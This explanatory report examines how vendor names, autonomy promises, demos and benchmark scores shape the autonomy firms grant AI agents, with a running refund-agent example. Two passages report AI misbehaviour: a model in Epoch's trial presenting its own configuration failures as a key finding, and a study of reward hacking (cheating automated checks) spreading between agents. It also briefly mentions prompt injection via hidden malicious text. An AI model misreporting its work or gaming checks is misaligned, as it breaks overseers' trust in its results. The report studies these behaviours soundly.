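# How vendor capability claims shape the autonomy organizations grant AI agents

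## What firms grant an AI agent and what vendors claim about it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A language model that only explains a shop's refund policy is a chatbot, but it becomes an agent if someone connects it to the shop's billing system so that it can issue refunds. Vendors, the companies that sell agents or the models and platforms they run on, tell the public what their products can do. Deployers, the organizations that put agents to work, decide which systems an agent may reach and what it may do without asking anyone. Vendors' claims presumably influence these decisions, but it is harder to establish how much they matter compared with everything else deployers consider.

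There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for deployers from Singapore's technology regulator, acknowledges this, as does Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that company's models. The definition above is close to Anthropic's, and a buyer can check whether a product meets it by asking which tools the product has. Because the term is loose, vendors can also engage in agent washing, which means selling a chatbot, assistant or scripted automation as an autonomous agent.

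### One refund agent, four settings

DeepL, a company known for machine translation, describes one of its own agents handling a refund. The agent opens the customer's ticket in a support platform, finds the customer in the account system, takes the dates and plan details from the billing system, and compares them with the firm's refund policy. These four steps only read information. In the fifth, the agent moves money by carrying out the refund in the billing system.

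A firm makes separate decisions about an agent's access and its autonomy. Access is the set of systems, data and credentials the agent can reach. Autonomy is what it may do without a person approving it first. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction, but it calls access "action-space" and, within it, separates permission to read a system from permission to change it. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that has very little access but a great deal of autonomy, because its only tool is a calculator and it runs all day with nobody watching. Another agent might have many tools but stop to ask its user for feedback.

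For the refund agent, a shop could choose among four settings:

- The agent can read only. It looks up the ticket, the purchase date and the policy, and tells a clerk what it found. Its credentials do not let it change anything.
- The agent proposes actions. It drafts the refund, with an amount and a reason, and the clerk enters it in the billing system or doesn't.
- The agent acts after approval. It submits the refund itself, the system holds the request, and the money goes out once a person approves.
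- The agent acts alone. The money goes out, and someone may look at the log afterwards.

The steps between these settings differ greatly in how much access they add. The shop can move the agent from reading to proposing without issuing new credentials. To let it act after approval, the shop has to give it credentials that can move money. Removing the person who approves then requires no new credentials, only a rule change by an administrator.

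*Set up two-party approvals*, a documentation page from the payments company Stripe, shows that a small change in settings can alter an agent's autonomy. When an agent starts a refund with a key that marks it as an agent, Stripe by default holds the refund until a human reviewer approves it. The shop's administrator can limit the rule to refunds above some amount, block agent refunds outright, or delete the rule.

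Thresholds make it easy to let an agent handle some cases alone and send others to a person. A sample refund agent from the software company DBOS escalates refunds on expensive orders to an administrator by email and processes the others itself. In the forum post *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer building a similar product for online shops asked other developers which safeguards would "make merchants comfortable removing manual approvals". One forum post is only anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that the seller may want the approval step gone as much as the buyer does.

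Actual deployments don't fit the list neatly. DeepL's agent works through a browser with a login, as an employee would, and IMDA warns that an agent with a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. If a "read only" agent uses a clerk's full login, it has all of the clerk's access, and only its instructions tell it not to make changes. Microsoft offers a feature in which an AI model makes the approval decision, so a firm can keep an approval step that involves no person, and the agent then acts alone under the definition used here.

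Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment at a distance. The levels of driving automation are a similar scale. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. They describe one imaginary agent at all five levels, keeping its model, tools and user request the same. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, which the developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. So even if a vendor proved all its claims about its refund agent, the shop would still have to decide how much autonomy to grant it.

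### Six kinds of claim

A capability claim is any public statement, name, score or demonstration by a vendor that implies what its agent can do. Six kinds matter here, and buyers will probably infer something different from each.

Buyers see a product's name before anything else, and people infer a role from it. Feng and colleagues consider "copilot", as in Microsoft Copilot, an apt metaphor for their lowest level of autonomy, where the user stays in charge throughout. They place OpenAI's Operator only one level higher, where user and agent share the work. A buyer who knew only the two names might guess that the difference in autonomy was much larger.

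When a vendor promises autonomy, customers may infer that nobody needs to watch the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists filling out online forms and updating customer records among the tedious tasks the model can handle, and adds that it can "help you autonomously install and test software". The last phrase leaves it unclear whether the user needs to be present, since "autonomously" suggests that the user can leave and "help you" suggests that they are still there.

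Buyers tend to infer ordinary performance from a demonstration that may show a best case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during pre-release testing. Such a demonstration establishes that something worked at least once. A shop with a thousand refunds a month needs to know how often an agent would get them wrong, even if a refund looks trivial next to designing a device.

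A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems, and its score may not predict how well an agent will handle the shop's refunds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but the agent's success rate on refunds could be higher or lower. The refunds may be far easier than the test's tasks, or they may depend on an old internal billing tool unlike anything in the test. Tim Sanders, an analyst at the software review company G2, told the trade publication CIO Dive in 2025 that he found it hard to rely on vendors' reliability statistics because products that work well in the lab face messier conditions outside it.

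Customer success stories encourage a firm to think it can do what a similar firm has done. Praise from early users has a similar effect. The headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an article on Anthropic's November release, compares the model to a senior colleague, and firms allow senior colleagues to work unsupervised. Buyers seldom learn from such stories how much access the agent had, who was checking its work, or how many other customers gave up.

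The last kind is the safety assurance, which concerns what an agent will refrain from doing, while the other five mostly concern what it can do. In the Chinese edition of the Astra launch page, OpenAI comes close to advising users on what permissions to grant. It calls the model its most aligned with human intent and tells users that they can therefore delegate tasks with more confidence and trust its judgement.

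### How capable agents are in late 2026

Many strong vendor claims are true. In testing before its November release, Anthropic's newest model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A reader who last looked at agents in 2024 or 2025 would be wrong to assume that a vendor who promises a lot is bluffing.

Models perform less evenly on ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the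 models under test. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found none that met the employee standard.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, which is encouraging for straightforward refunds, such as a return with a receipt inside the policy window. But the same queue also contains more open-ended cases, such as a customer who disputes half of a charge under a policy that doesn't quite cover the situation.

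### From claim to outcome

Suppose a vendor advertises autonomous refunds and a shop then lets the agent act alone. The claim caused the outcome only if four things happened: the claim reached someone at the shop, it changed that person's belief about what the agent can do, that belief changed the permission the shop granted, and the permission changed the outcome, for example by making refunds quicker or letting money go to a fraudster.

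Any of these links can fail. A manager may discount everything a salesperson says. The executive impressed by a demonstration may not be the administrator who sets the approval rule. A shop may grant an agent too much autonomy and still avoid an accident. So an experiment showing that descriptions change beliefs is not enough to show that they change permissions, and an accident that follows a bold advertisement may have had another cause. The way to test each step is to ask whether the shop would have chosen a narrower setting if the vendor had claimed less.

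There are at least four other reasons why it might have chosen the wide one.

Experience with an agent is the most obvious influence on how much autonomy people grant it. Anthropic's usage study covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which has an auto-approve setting that lets it act without asking for approval each time. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust building with use. That seems right, though people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the tool from the start.

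Default settings also affect how much autonomy firms grant. Claude Code asks for approval of every action until the user changes the setting, and Anthropic says part of the rise in autonomy may come from users adjusting the product because they prefer it to act more independently. If a product shipped with approvals switched off, a firm could grant it full autonomy without anyone there holding a particular belief about what it can do.

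Cost and competition can also lead firms to give agents more autonomy. Reviewing refunds takes staff time, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. A shop may stop requiring approvals because the queue is three days long. Pressure can also come from boards and executives. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told CIO Dive that he had spoken to 350 boards and executive teams over two years and found them all very excited about agents.

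Finally, the models are improving. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because a model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Its own trial was enough for it to partly automate that step in its daily work. Improvement is also the hardest alternative explanation to rule out when measuring the effect of vendor claims, because better models lead vendors to make bolder claims and firms to grant wider permissions, even if the claims and permissions don't affect each other.

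Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top one in a thousand) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that capability alone does not explain the growth. Vendors' claims are also most prominent at launch, so the lack of jumps is some evidence against the idea that announcements drive autonomy. That evidence is limited, because a firm may take months to act on what it reads in a launch post.

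These explanations overlap. The vendor usually chooses the default. A vendor's claim may persuade a firm to adopt the product, and experience then determines how much autonomy the firm grants it. Boards may be excited because of what vendors told them, in which case vendor claims act indirectly, through board pressure.

### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance is trusting a system with more than its real performance justifies, and under-reliance is withholding work that it would do well enough. Both cost money. In an invented example for the refund agent, a human check costs $3 of staff time, a wrong refund costs the shop $60, and the checker catches every mistake. Checking every refund then pays for itself if the agent is wrong more than 5% of the time.

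| Agent's error rate | Cost of checking 1,000 refunds | Cost of errors if nobody checks | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3,000 | $1,200 | Under-reliance: checking wastes $1,800 |
| 10% | $3,000 | $6,000 | Over-reliance: not checking loses $3,000 |

Everything turns on the error rate for this shop's own refunds, and that is the number a buyer is trying to guess from a name, a demonstration or a score. (The sum also treats all errors alike. A single $5,000 refund to a fraudster would upset it, which is one reason for thresholds.)

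Checkers also miss some mistakes. If they miss half, the break-even error rate doubles to 10%, because each check is worth half as much. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA is concerned about automation bias, in which users over-trust systems that have performed reliably in the past. Experience may therefore not correct a misleading claim, since a clerk who sees a long run of correct refunds may stop reading them. Over-reliance can also occur when an agent does not act alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales, notes the risk even at Level 1 of a widely used scale. If an agent only proposes refunds but a clerk accepts all of them, the agent is in practice deciding them.

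Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because work done slowly but correctly does not make news. Anthropic argues that it is common. Its researchers describe a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. They cite data from the company's own staff, for whom success on the hardest coding tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells the product it was measuring and gains if customers give it more autonomy, so the overhang is both a research finding and a capability claim.

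## Product names, promises of autonomy and demonstrations

Vendors usually promise autonomy on the product page, give advice on supervision in the documentation, and set out liability in the contract. An executive may read only the product page, and an administrator only the documentation. Reading all three together gives a better idea of how much autonomy the vendor expects customers to grant.

### Promises and small print

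Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, writes documents, sends email, schedules meetings and manages files. On a web page that helps organizations adopt it, Microsoft promises "a completed result, not just a draft or recommendation" and tells users "You can step away". In *Get started with Cowork*, a support page from August 2026, Microsoft advises users to treat documents, emails and messages as drafts and to monitor results closely. It adds that "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf".

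The two pages differ on whether the email is a completed result or a draft, but on both, Cowork pauses for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending, sharing, posting or scheduling. The support page adds payments and changes to accounts. By default, then, Cowork waits for approval before taking these actions, even if the user has stepped away.

Users can loosen the approval requirements. When they set up a recurring task, they may be able to give the necessary approvals in advance so that it runs unattended. Microsoft also describes a "Don't ask again" option in an FAQ written for Cowork's preview stage. Selecting it once lets the agent take similar actions, such as sending further emails, without approval for the rest of the conversation. The same FAQ excludes work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings.

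Users also hear the promise from people they trust more than a vendor. In *Cowork now available in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Duke University's IT office told its users that Cowork could "keep projects moving in the background while you focus on higher-priority tasks".

The gap between marketing and documentation is wider in customer service. Salesforce advertises its agent platform, Agentforce, as "24/7 autonomous support at enterprise scale" and offers customers a "limitless digital labor force". IT Brew (2025) found that Salesforce's resource page defined agentic AI as technology that lets agents "act autonomously without human oversight". Yet when Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025) addresses whether all agents are fully autonomous, it says only that customers determine how they use the product and that different agents allow different levels of autonomy. The FAQ also states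 that the customer "assumes all responsibility for Agent output".

For some decisions, Salesforce prohibits the autonomy that its own definition describes. The August 2025 version of its *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* bars customers from using its AI for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a human makes the final decision and considers more than the AI's recommendation. This rule presumably doesn't cover an ordinary $40 refund, but it might cover a decision about someone's insurance claim.

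Salesforce's standard contract, the *Main Services Agreement*, defines the company's services by how the documentation describes them. The documentation therefore has more contractual weight than the advertising, including any product page that persuaded a customer to buy, though the law on deceptive claims may add protections. Customers also agree that their purchases don't depend on public comments about future features. Relying on such comments is a real risk with agents. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told CIO Dive in 2025 that software vendors were building agents into all their tools but "haven't released much".

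The third clause bars customers from accessing the services to monitor their "availability, performance or functionality", or for other benchmarking. Read literally, it would stop a shop from measuring how often its own agent gets refunds wrong. Salesforce can hardly intend that, since it lists a testing tool for Agentforce among its AI resources. But the clause probably discourages outsiders from publishing independent comparisons that would help buyers check the advertising.

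Salesforce says on the same page that advertises autonomous support that agents work within guardrails and can pass difficult cases to human staff. A careful reader of that page alone would not conclude that no staff need to be available.

Some of the boldest claims are about coding agents. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". Less than three months later, it wrote about making Devin a more "collaborative" teammate, which suggests that someone works alongside it. Contrary Research reports that in July 2025 the company bought Windsurf, a code editor for human programmers with a built-in AI agent. Newer product descriptions again stress the user's absence. Product Hunt's 2026 listing *Devin by Cognition* advertises an agent that "keeps working when you close your laptop". A buyer can learn from this that the agent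 runs without the user's computer, but not who checks the code before it goes live.

Vendors have a decent reason for making customers responsible, since a vendor like Salesforce doesn't write a customer's refund policy or decide which credentials the agent gets. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, a Newsweek opinion article, Sweeney (2026) objects that vendors sell the license and then "transfer the burden of workflow redesign, training, and risk to the customer". She wants them to share accountability for the outcomes they promise. Her argument is strongest where the vendor knows more than the buyer, because the vendor can see how its agent fails across many customers, while each customer sees only its own failures. For now, someone who sets permissions should give more weight to the documentation than to the product page, because the documentation is more specific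 about which actions a person should check.

### Agent washing

Product names are an even weaker guide to what a product can do than vendors' promises. Salesforce's product page lists "Agentforce (formerly Einstein Copilot)", while Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026) gives Einstein Copilot's current name as Agentforce Assistant. The same product line has been called a copilot, an agent and an assistant. The product may have gained abilities along the way, and Salesforce now describes it as making action plans and carrying them out, so the renaming doesn't prove agent washing. But a buyer can't tell from the new name whether anything else changed.

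The research and advisory company Gartner published the best-known figure on agent washing in a June 2025 press release. Gartner (2025) accused many vendors of the practice and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real.

Gartner published very little about how it arrived at its estimate of 130 real vendors. The press release doesn't list them, give a test for what counts as real, or provide a total more exact than "thousands". The 130 would be 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but only 2.6% of 5,000. The release also reports a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but that poll was about how much their organizations had invested in agents, and the release doesn't connect it to the estimate. For more detail, Gartner refers its paying clients to a report on avoiding failure with agentic AI.

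ITPro's *The tech industry is becoming swamped with agentic AI solutions* later restated Gartner's estimate with more certainty, reporting that the firm had "identified" just 130 real products. The original figure was an estimate of the number of vendors. OneReach.ai, a vendor, uses the figure in its marketing. On *Complimentary Gartner Report*, a page offering a free Gartner report, the company cites the 130, asks "Are You Betting on the Right Provider?" and presents itself as an example of a specialist provider. The page also carries Gartner's disclaimer that its research consists of opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

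Gartner sells advice to technology buyers, who have more reason to pay for it if most vendors are fake. It also sells to vendors, who advertise its rankings. Salesforce's European product page cites Gartner's naming it a Leader in conversational AI platforms for 2026, but buyers can't tell from that category's name whether an agent can be trusted to operate a billing system unsupervised. These commercial interests don't make Gartner's estimate wrong, but it is best read as an experienced analyst firm's opinion that most products sold as agents in mid-2025 did not deserve the name.

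How many vendors deserve the label "agentic AI" depends on the definition. HFS Research's *Stop falling for ‘agentic-washing’ and demand proof before purchase* reserves it for products that can break down goals, choose tools across systems, remember context and recover from failure. By that standard, HFS, which sells research to buyers, counts Automation Anywhere's Co-Pilot and UiPath's Autopilot as useful automation with modest autonomy. It describes ServiceNow's AI Agents as limited to the skills and policies that someone configures. A refund agent with a single billing tool might fail the HFS test but could still send money to the wrong person.

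Vendors also disagree about whether the definition of an agent includes human approval. *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) compares two definitions aimed at marketers. The definition from Klaviyo, a marketing software company, includes human sign-off, while the one in Amazon's guide leaves it out. A shop that bought from both could reasonably get two different ideas of how much supervision an "agent" needs.

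Gartner's later notes address autonomy more directly. In the public summary of *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026), Gartner warns heads of technology companies that those who promised fully autonomous agents now risk losing customers. Buyers had expected to cut staff and are now examining the cost of human oversight. Gartner's advice to sellers includes using metrics that "redefine ROI in your favor".

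The summary has no figures, but if it is right, bold claims do not always lead to wide permissions. These customers seem to have believed the promise enough to plan for fewer employees, but they still kept people overseeing the agents. The claim changed how much they expected to save, while something else, perhaps early experience or the vendor's own documentation, determined how much autonomy they granted.

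Companies use supply chain planning software to decide what to make, store and ship. Gartner (2026) reported in May that most agentic features in this market interpreted questions, made recommendations or held conversations. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx set a demanding standard for autonomous planning, under which the software must generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Gartner judged that vendors who claimed they could meet this standard before 2027 were overstating what was possible. This forecast covered about seven months in one market, so it is weak evidence about coding agents or about what planning software will do in 2028. Gartner still recommended automating frequent, well-defined tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as routine changes to restocking settings.

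### When the label is wrong

Mislabelling can lead to too much trust or too little, depending on what the product does. For example, a vendor might call a refund script an agent when all it does is pay any customer with a receipt less than 30 days old. The shop may be annoyed that every unusual case still goes to a clerk. But the script follows its rule even when a customer sends a moving email, and its mistakes are predictable. It becomes risky mainly if the shop believes the label and removes the clerk, because a fraudster who learns the rule can exploit it repeatedly.

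A real agent can read the moving email and respond to it, which makes it useful but also gives it more ways to go wrong. Microsoft warns that Cowork may misread instructions or be deceived by malicious text hidden in a website or other content. A vendor that describes a capable agent as dependable isn't agent washing, because the product really is an agent. The danger is that the shop relies on that description and gives the agent credentials and a high refund limit.

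Warnings about agent washing can mislead buyers if they imply that a real agent is a better product. Salesforce, for example, has been moving parts of Agentforce toward fixed rules. When it launched a new version in October 2025, the company presented a scripting language that gives customers "more determinism and more control", according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025). The Information then reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on large language models (LLMs). "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Her reasons included the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions.

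Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce called this account an oversimplification. Salesforce says a language model works out what the customer wants and fixed logic carries out critical actions. For refunds, the model would read the complaint and a rule would decide whether to pay and how much. A buyer who had learned to look down on scripted products might rate this design lower because of its fixed rules, even though they make it safer.

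### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration can be convincing because the buyer watches the agent work, but the vendor chooses the task and can pick one that suits the product. The vendor can also record several attempts and show only the best. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in five, a team that records ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success on video. Viewers of that video can't distinguish the agent from one that almost never fails.

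Editing a demonstration removes waiting time and dead ends. It can also hide human help, such as someone preparing the files, rewording the request until it worked, or taking over at a difficult point. Cowork may hand control back to the user when a site requires extra sign-in steps or restricts automated visitors. A demonstration on a site without those obstacles would be genuine, but it would give a poor idea of how long a user can leave the agent unattended.

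The standard example is a Google video from December 2023, in which its new Gemini model appeared to chat in real time with a person who was drawing and playing games in front of a camera. Google had prompted the model with still images from the footage and with written text. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced delays and shortened the model's replies, but it did not mention the still images. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader on the project, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. His reply answered the suspicion that Google had invented the outputs, but not the complaint that the video gave viewers the wrong idea of how people would have to use the model, which buyers need to know.

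When Cognition launched Devin a few months later, it claimed that the agent had completed real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and released a video of one. In April 2024 the software developer Carl Brown went through the footage on YouTube and argued that Devin had not delivered what the client asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself. Here the dispute was over whether the agent had done the job at all, which a viewer could judge only by comparing the video with the client's original request.

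Public deployments are harder to stage than demonstrations. Salesforce runs Agentforce on its own help site, where anyone can try it, and in 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company's AI was 93% accurate. Salesforce Ben, a news site for the company's users, said it was unclear how that figure would translate into solved help cases, and noted that the help agent had given mixed results. More broadly, it objected that no two implementations are alike, so other customers can't infer anything about their own from the score.

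Even if the 93% figure from the interview is correct, it is too low for the shop in the invented example above to leave its refund agent unchecked. At $3 per check and $60 per mistake, 70 wrong refunds in a thousand would cost $4,200, while checking all thousand would cost $3,000.

Customers produce demonstrations too, sometimes at the vendor's suggestion. Microsoft advises employees who promote Cowork inside their organizations to run a live demo, collect "two or three concrete success stories" to share, and post the best ones on LinkedIn. It also recommends a feedback survey, but employees are less likely to post the results there.

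### Why vendors don't simply write more cautiously

Vendors can reply that a cautious description goes out of date quickly. When Gartner published its estimate in June 2025, its analyst Anushree Verma said that current models lacked the maturity to "autonomously achieve complex business goals". Less than 18 months later, Anthropic's newest model completed its 30 hours of work on Fermat's Last Theorem. A vendor whose documentation still repeated Verma's sentence would now be encouraging customers to rely on its agents too little, and those customers would be paying people to check work that no longer needed checking.

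This is a good reason to revise descriptions often, but not to promise autonomy in advance. Cognition's 2024 slogan fits the coding agents of late 2026 much better than it fitted Devin at launch, but a customer who granted access in 2024 gave it to the earlier product.

Some vendors publish limits. On Salesforce's website, Kaitlyn Castañeira Gizzi, a product marketing director at the company, rules out medical advice because "99.9% accuracy doesn't work in this industry". This is unusually useful to a buyer because it names a task and explains why even a very good score would not be enough. Other admissions also promote a product. Salesforce concedes that inconsistent output makes language models unreliable for businesses that want to deploy agents, and it sells a remedy, the fixed logic offered with Agentforce.

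General warnings are less informative, partly because nobody has much reason to remove them. In its FAQ for the Cowork preview, Microsoft cautioned that complex tasks with many dependencies "might not always complete as expected". The support page of August 2026 has the same wording, although Cowork was by then generally available to organizations. A dated failure rate would have shown buyers whether the product still had the same weakness or someone had copied the sentence across.

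## What published benchmark scores say about unattended work

A benchmark score is usually an average, the share of tasks a model completed under conditions the tester chose. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 is an example. A shop considering letting an agent issue refunds without approval needs to know how often the agent gets the shop's own refunds wrong, how much damage those errors do, and whether anyone notices them.

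An average benchmark score doesn't show how an agent fails. An agent that fails on 27% of refunds by stopping and asking for help is slow but fairly safe to leave unattended. An agent that fails on 2% by paying the wrong customer and reporting success may not be, although its score is far higher.

### One success and a hundred in a row

A vendor filming ten attempts at a task needs only one to succeed, but an organization deploying the agent usually needs all of them to succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *p* to the power *k*, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

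Two agents with the same average score can differ widely in how likely they are to succeed on every attempt at a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its test tasks six times per model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average would be 50%, and its chance of six successes in six attempts at a randomly chosen task would be about 34%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average, but only a 1.6% chance of six straight successes.

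The first agent is much more useful to the shop because the shop could find out which third of refunds it handles reliably and give it only those, whereas sorting the refunds would not help with the second agent.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time, a run of 100 independent actions has about a 37% chance of being free of errors (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% per action, the chance is about 90%.

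This calculation treats every error as final, which is often too pessimistic. Agents can reread their work, run a test and try again. An agent that caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors would raise the 99% to an effective 99.9%. But recovery depends on the action. An agent can repeat a failed search of the account system without harm, but it may be unable to recall money it has sent to a fraudster.

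Assuming that errors are independent is also a simplification, because they tend to cluster. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, it will make at least one on nearly two days in three, and usually no more than two in a day. If they all come from an occasional misreading of the refund policy that affects a whole day's work, every refund will be wrong on about one day in 100, and there will be no errors on the other days. At $60 per mistake, that one day costs $6,000. A daily spending limit suits this pattern better than spot checks, which suit independent errors.

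Failures can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A firm whose agents share a work log therefore can't multiply their individual failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail together.

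The 37% figure also applies only where one error spoils the whole run. A hundred separate refunds are a hundred short tasks, and the shop only needs enough of them to be right that checking them would cost more than it saves.

### A week of human work, half the time

Some vendors and commentators describe capability in hours instead of percentages. They usually take the idea from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability.

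METR hires professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By spring 2026 the leading models were near the limit of the test, and METR marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and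 that the length of task they can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would, and they fail half the time on tasks at the horizon. A manager could easily take a week-long horizon to mean that it is safe to leave the agent alone for a week, but METR rejects this reading in its FAQ.

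A deployer would prefer a horizon at 99% success, which METR doesn't report. Estimating it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's method does allow a rough calculation, because it assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. If a model's 80% horizon were a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon would be about one two-hundredth of its 50% horizon. A 40-hour horizon at 50% success would then shrink to about 12 minutes at 99%. This estimate is too uncertain to use for setting permissions, because it relies on the part of the curve with the least data, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

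The tasks also differ from most office work. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's context. In its 2025 work, agents did worse on messier tasks.

Companies' internal data support the same conclusion. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, an eight-hour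 benchmark horizon would correspond to about 15 minutes on internal tasks. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so the exact ratios matter less than their rough size.

The horizons are imprecise even for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two human testers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

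In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. A refund probably takes a clerk somewhere between two and 30 minutes, so the time it takes is a poor guide to whether an agent will get it right.

### Paid projects and a research group's own tasks

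Two other tests come closer to the deployer's question, because people judge whether the finished work is good enough to use.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers. Human graders decided whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

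In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, at a high effort setting, matched a professional on 41.3% of projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each did so on about 21%. Thirteen months earlier, agents failed almost every project. Even at the highest of these rates, a client who sent out the work unchecked would be disappointed more often than not.

In the original study, graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%. A client without training can spot a missing file or a video that stops halfway, but may need a professional to see that a floor plan is bad. As agents improve, the obvious failures may disappear first, which would make the remaining ones harder to catch. The rise in the headline score from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't show whether this has happened.

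The second test is Epoch AI's trial on its own work, which no model passed. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff wrote a list of requirements for each task, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch was happy to automate it. Hong and colleagues point out that models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the job is done. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

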